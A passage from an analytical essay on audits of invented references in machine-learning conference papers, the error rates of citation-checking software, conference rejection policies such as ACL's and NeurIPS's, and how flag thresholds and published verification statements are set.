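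Sakai and colleagues recommend further checks when a paper has three or four suspect references, because extraction errors rarely occur several times in one paper. But 199 of the 295 affected papers (67%) had only one or two, so checking only papers with three or more would miss them.

Finding one affected paper takes 1.8 checks among papers with three or more suspect references, about 7 among papers with two, and 18 among papers with one. A conference should check papers with a single suspect reference if finding one more affected paper is worth the effort of at least 18 checks.

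Other audits also found invented references spread thinly across many papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. As a baseline for false alarms, they used the rate of unmatched references from before language models became common. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points.

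### Small error rates in large bibliographies

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used a program called RefChecker to check the references in accepted papers from four leading machine-learning and computer-security conferences. They counted a reference as a failure only if the work did not exist or its author list was badly wrong. Usually fewer than 1% of references failed, but about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, had at least two that were probably invented.

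The two figures are compatible even if invented references don't cluster in particular papers. If a paper has 50 references and each has an independent 0.7% chance of being invented, the chance that two or more are invented is 4.8%.

An earlier analysis by the detection company GPTZero found invented references in only about 1.1% of the same year's NeurIPS papers. The gap may come partly from different definitions and partly from references that GPTZero missed. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn ran their own program, Hallucinator, on 50 of the papers that GPTZero had identified, and they confirmed 36 invented references that GPTZero had not listed.

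Some of the gap could also be false alarms. Hallucinator flagged 172 of the 2,649 references in those 50 papers, and a manual check confirmed 107. Of the 65 false alarms, 32 came from misreading the PDF, 23 from mismatched author lists and 10 from works missing from the databases. That means 62% of the flags were correct, but these papers were already known to contain invented references. The program wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the genuine references. At that rate, if only 0.5% of references were invented, as might be true of ordinary papers, at most about one flag in six would be correct.

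In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such programs on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which had problems.

| Program | Problem references missed, out of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

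The test covered only three documents and counted errors such as a wrong DOI as problems, so it does not directly measure how well the programs find invented works. But it supports Badalova and Mayr's advice not to treat a program's output as a final decision. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) gives a similar warning. An automatic check could not verify 939 references in AI survey papers. Of these, 78.5% were probably parsing failures, 16.4% had broken links and only 5.1% had no close match in the databases.

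### ACL's decision

According to ACL, an automated system searched the final versions of papers accepted for its 2026 conference, and senior organizers reviewed every reference it flagged. They found references to non-existent works in over 100 papers and rejected all of those papers. ACL later required the affected papers to go through the normal resubmission process.

This zero-tolerance rule made one invented reference enough for rejection, but it set a high standard of proof by requiring a person to confirm that the reference was invented.

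People disagree about whether one invented reference should be enough to reject a paper. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, argues that conferences should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result, because authors cite earlier work as evidence. On this view, it doesn't matter how many references are invented or whether the paper's conclusions are correct. She criticizes the NeurIPS board, which had said that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Stringhini and Blackburn also favor rejection, partly because an invented reference suggests that nobody checked the rest of the paper.

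Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties and think a correction is often enough when a paper has only a few invented references. They found a non-existent paper listed in Google Scholar, so an author could copy an invented reference without using AI. Their study appeared in the proceedings of the ACL conference that rejected the 100 papers.

There is some evidence that invented references accompany other faults. In their reference audit, Zhao and colleagues found that manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators contained invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, even though arXiv's moderation is not designed to check reference lists. A more direct test would compare the accuracy of ordinary claims in papers with and without invented references. That would show how well one invented reference predicts errors in the rest of a paper, but it would not settle Jessica's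 other argument, that tolerating a few encourages authors to take chances.

### Why an accusation and a certificate need opposite thresholds

The cost formulas show why rejecting a paper for misconduct, which accuses its authors, needs the opposite threshold from certifying a report, which vouches for it to readers.

A wrong accusation makes B, the harm from rejection, very large. With R = 4 and B = 20, a publisher should reject without review only if P is above 80%. If B rises to 400 because rejection would damage someone's career, the threshold rises to 99%. arXiv sets a similarly high bar for suspending authors for a year. Its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that it requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation".

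For a certificate, the largest loss usually comes from accepting an unfit text (L). With R = 4 and B = 20, raising L from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold for acceptance from 5% to 0.4%.

In the 60-claim example, a publisher might certify texts with no flags and accuse the writer of carelessness only if there are seven or more. About 68% of texts would have one to six flags and get neither. ACL papers with one suspect reference also fall in between. They have a 5.5% chance of containing a reference confirmed to be invented, which is far too low for an accusation but high enough to withhold a certificate until someone looks up the suspect reference.

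NeurIPS (2026) published a rule with three outcomes for its position papers, though the rule concerned AI-written prose rather than false claims. Software divided each paper into passages of about 100 words and flagged those that appeared AI-written. The organizers rejected papers with at least 90% of passages flagged. They also rejected papers above 80% if there was other evidence against the authors, such as another rejected submission, and papers above 50% if the authors had not declared any AI use. For the remaining papers between 80% and 90%, authors could submit drafts to show how they had written the text. The organizers rejected 18.4% of submissions outright and required evidence for 12.7%.

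Lowering the threshold when there is other evidence is reasonable in principle, because a violation is then more likely for the same number of flags. But the thresholds apply only to passages of about 100 words. With passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of submissions would have scored at least 90%, compared with 12.7% at the shorter length.

### Adjusting the threshold for length

No fixed limit on the number or share of flagged claims works for texts of every length. A wholly true text of 600 claims gets 30 false alarms on average, so a limit of six flags would reject nearly all such texts. A limit of 10% flagged would almost never reject a wholly true text of 600 claims, but it would reject 8.6% of wholly true texts with 10 claims.

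A publisher that rejects every text with at least the number of flags shown in the table will reject at most 5% of wholly true texts, if the checker's false alarms are independent.

| Claims | Reject at | As a share of claims | Texts with three false claims caught | Texts with a tenth of claims false caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 flags | 30% | 80% | 6% |
| 60 | 7 flags | 12% | 27% | 82% |
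| 200 | 16 flags | 8% | 17% | nearly all |
| 600 | 40 flags | 7% | 10% | nearly all |

As a text gets longer, counting flags becomes a better way to detect a high error rate but a worse way to detect a few errors. If a few errors matter, a person has to check each flag, and the checker has to miss a smaller share of false claims as the text grows. To keep the chance of missing any false claim at 5%, the checker can miss 1.7% of false claims in a text with 60 claims, but only 0.17% in a text with 600.

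These limits are too low if false alarms cluster. With a correlation of 0.1 between false alarms, a limit of seven flags would reject about 15% of entirely true 60-claim texts instead of 3%, and the limit would have to rise to 13. It is safer to set the limit by running the checker on texts that people have already found sound, grouped by length, and counting the flags.

### What a published verdict should state

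"Fact-checked" or "95% supported" tells a reader very little about the chance of an error. A more useful statement might read as follows:

> The system found 60 claims in this report and flagged four. An editor confirmed that three were true and corrected the fourth. We also fully checked a random sample of 40 earlier reports of similar length that had passed the same process. Eleven still contained at least one false claim (27.5%, 95% confidence interval 16% to 43%). We did not check whether this report leaves out anything important.

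The figure from earlier reports is the most valuable part, because it measures the whole process, including claims the extractor missed and errors that cluster. Producing it requires people to check whole reports, which is probably why publishers rarely provide it.

The publisher should also say how it defines a claim, when it set the threshold, and what share of reports it rejects or sends to a person. If some claims could do serious harm, it should list them in the statement and say who checked each one. It should date the statement and name the versions of the writing model and the checker.
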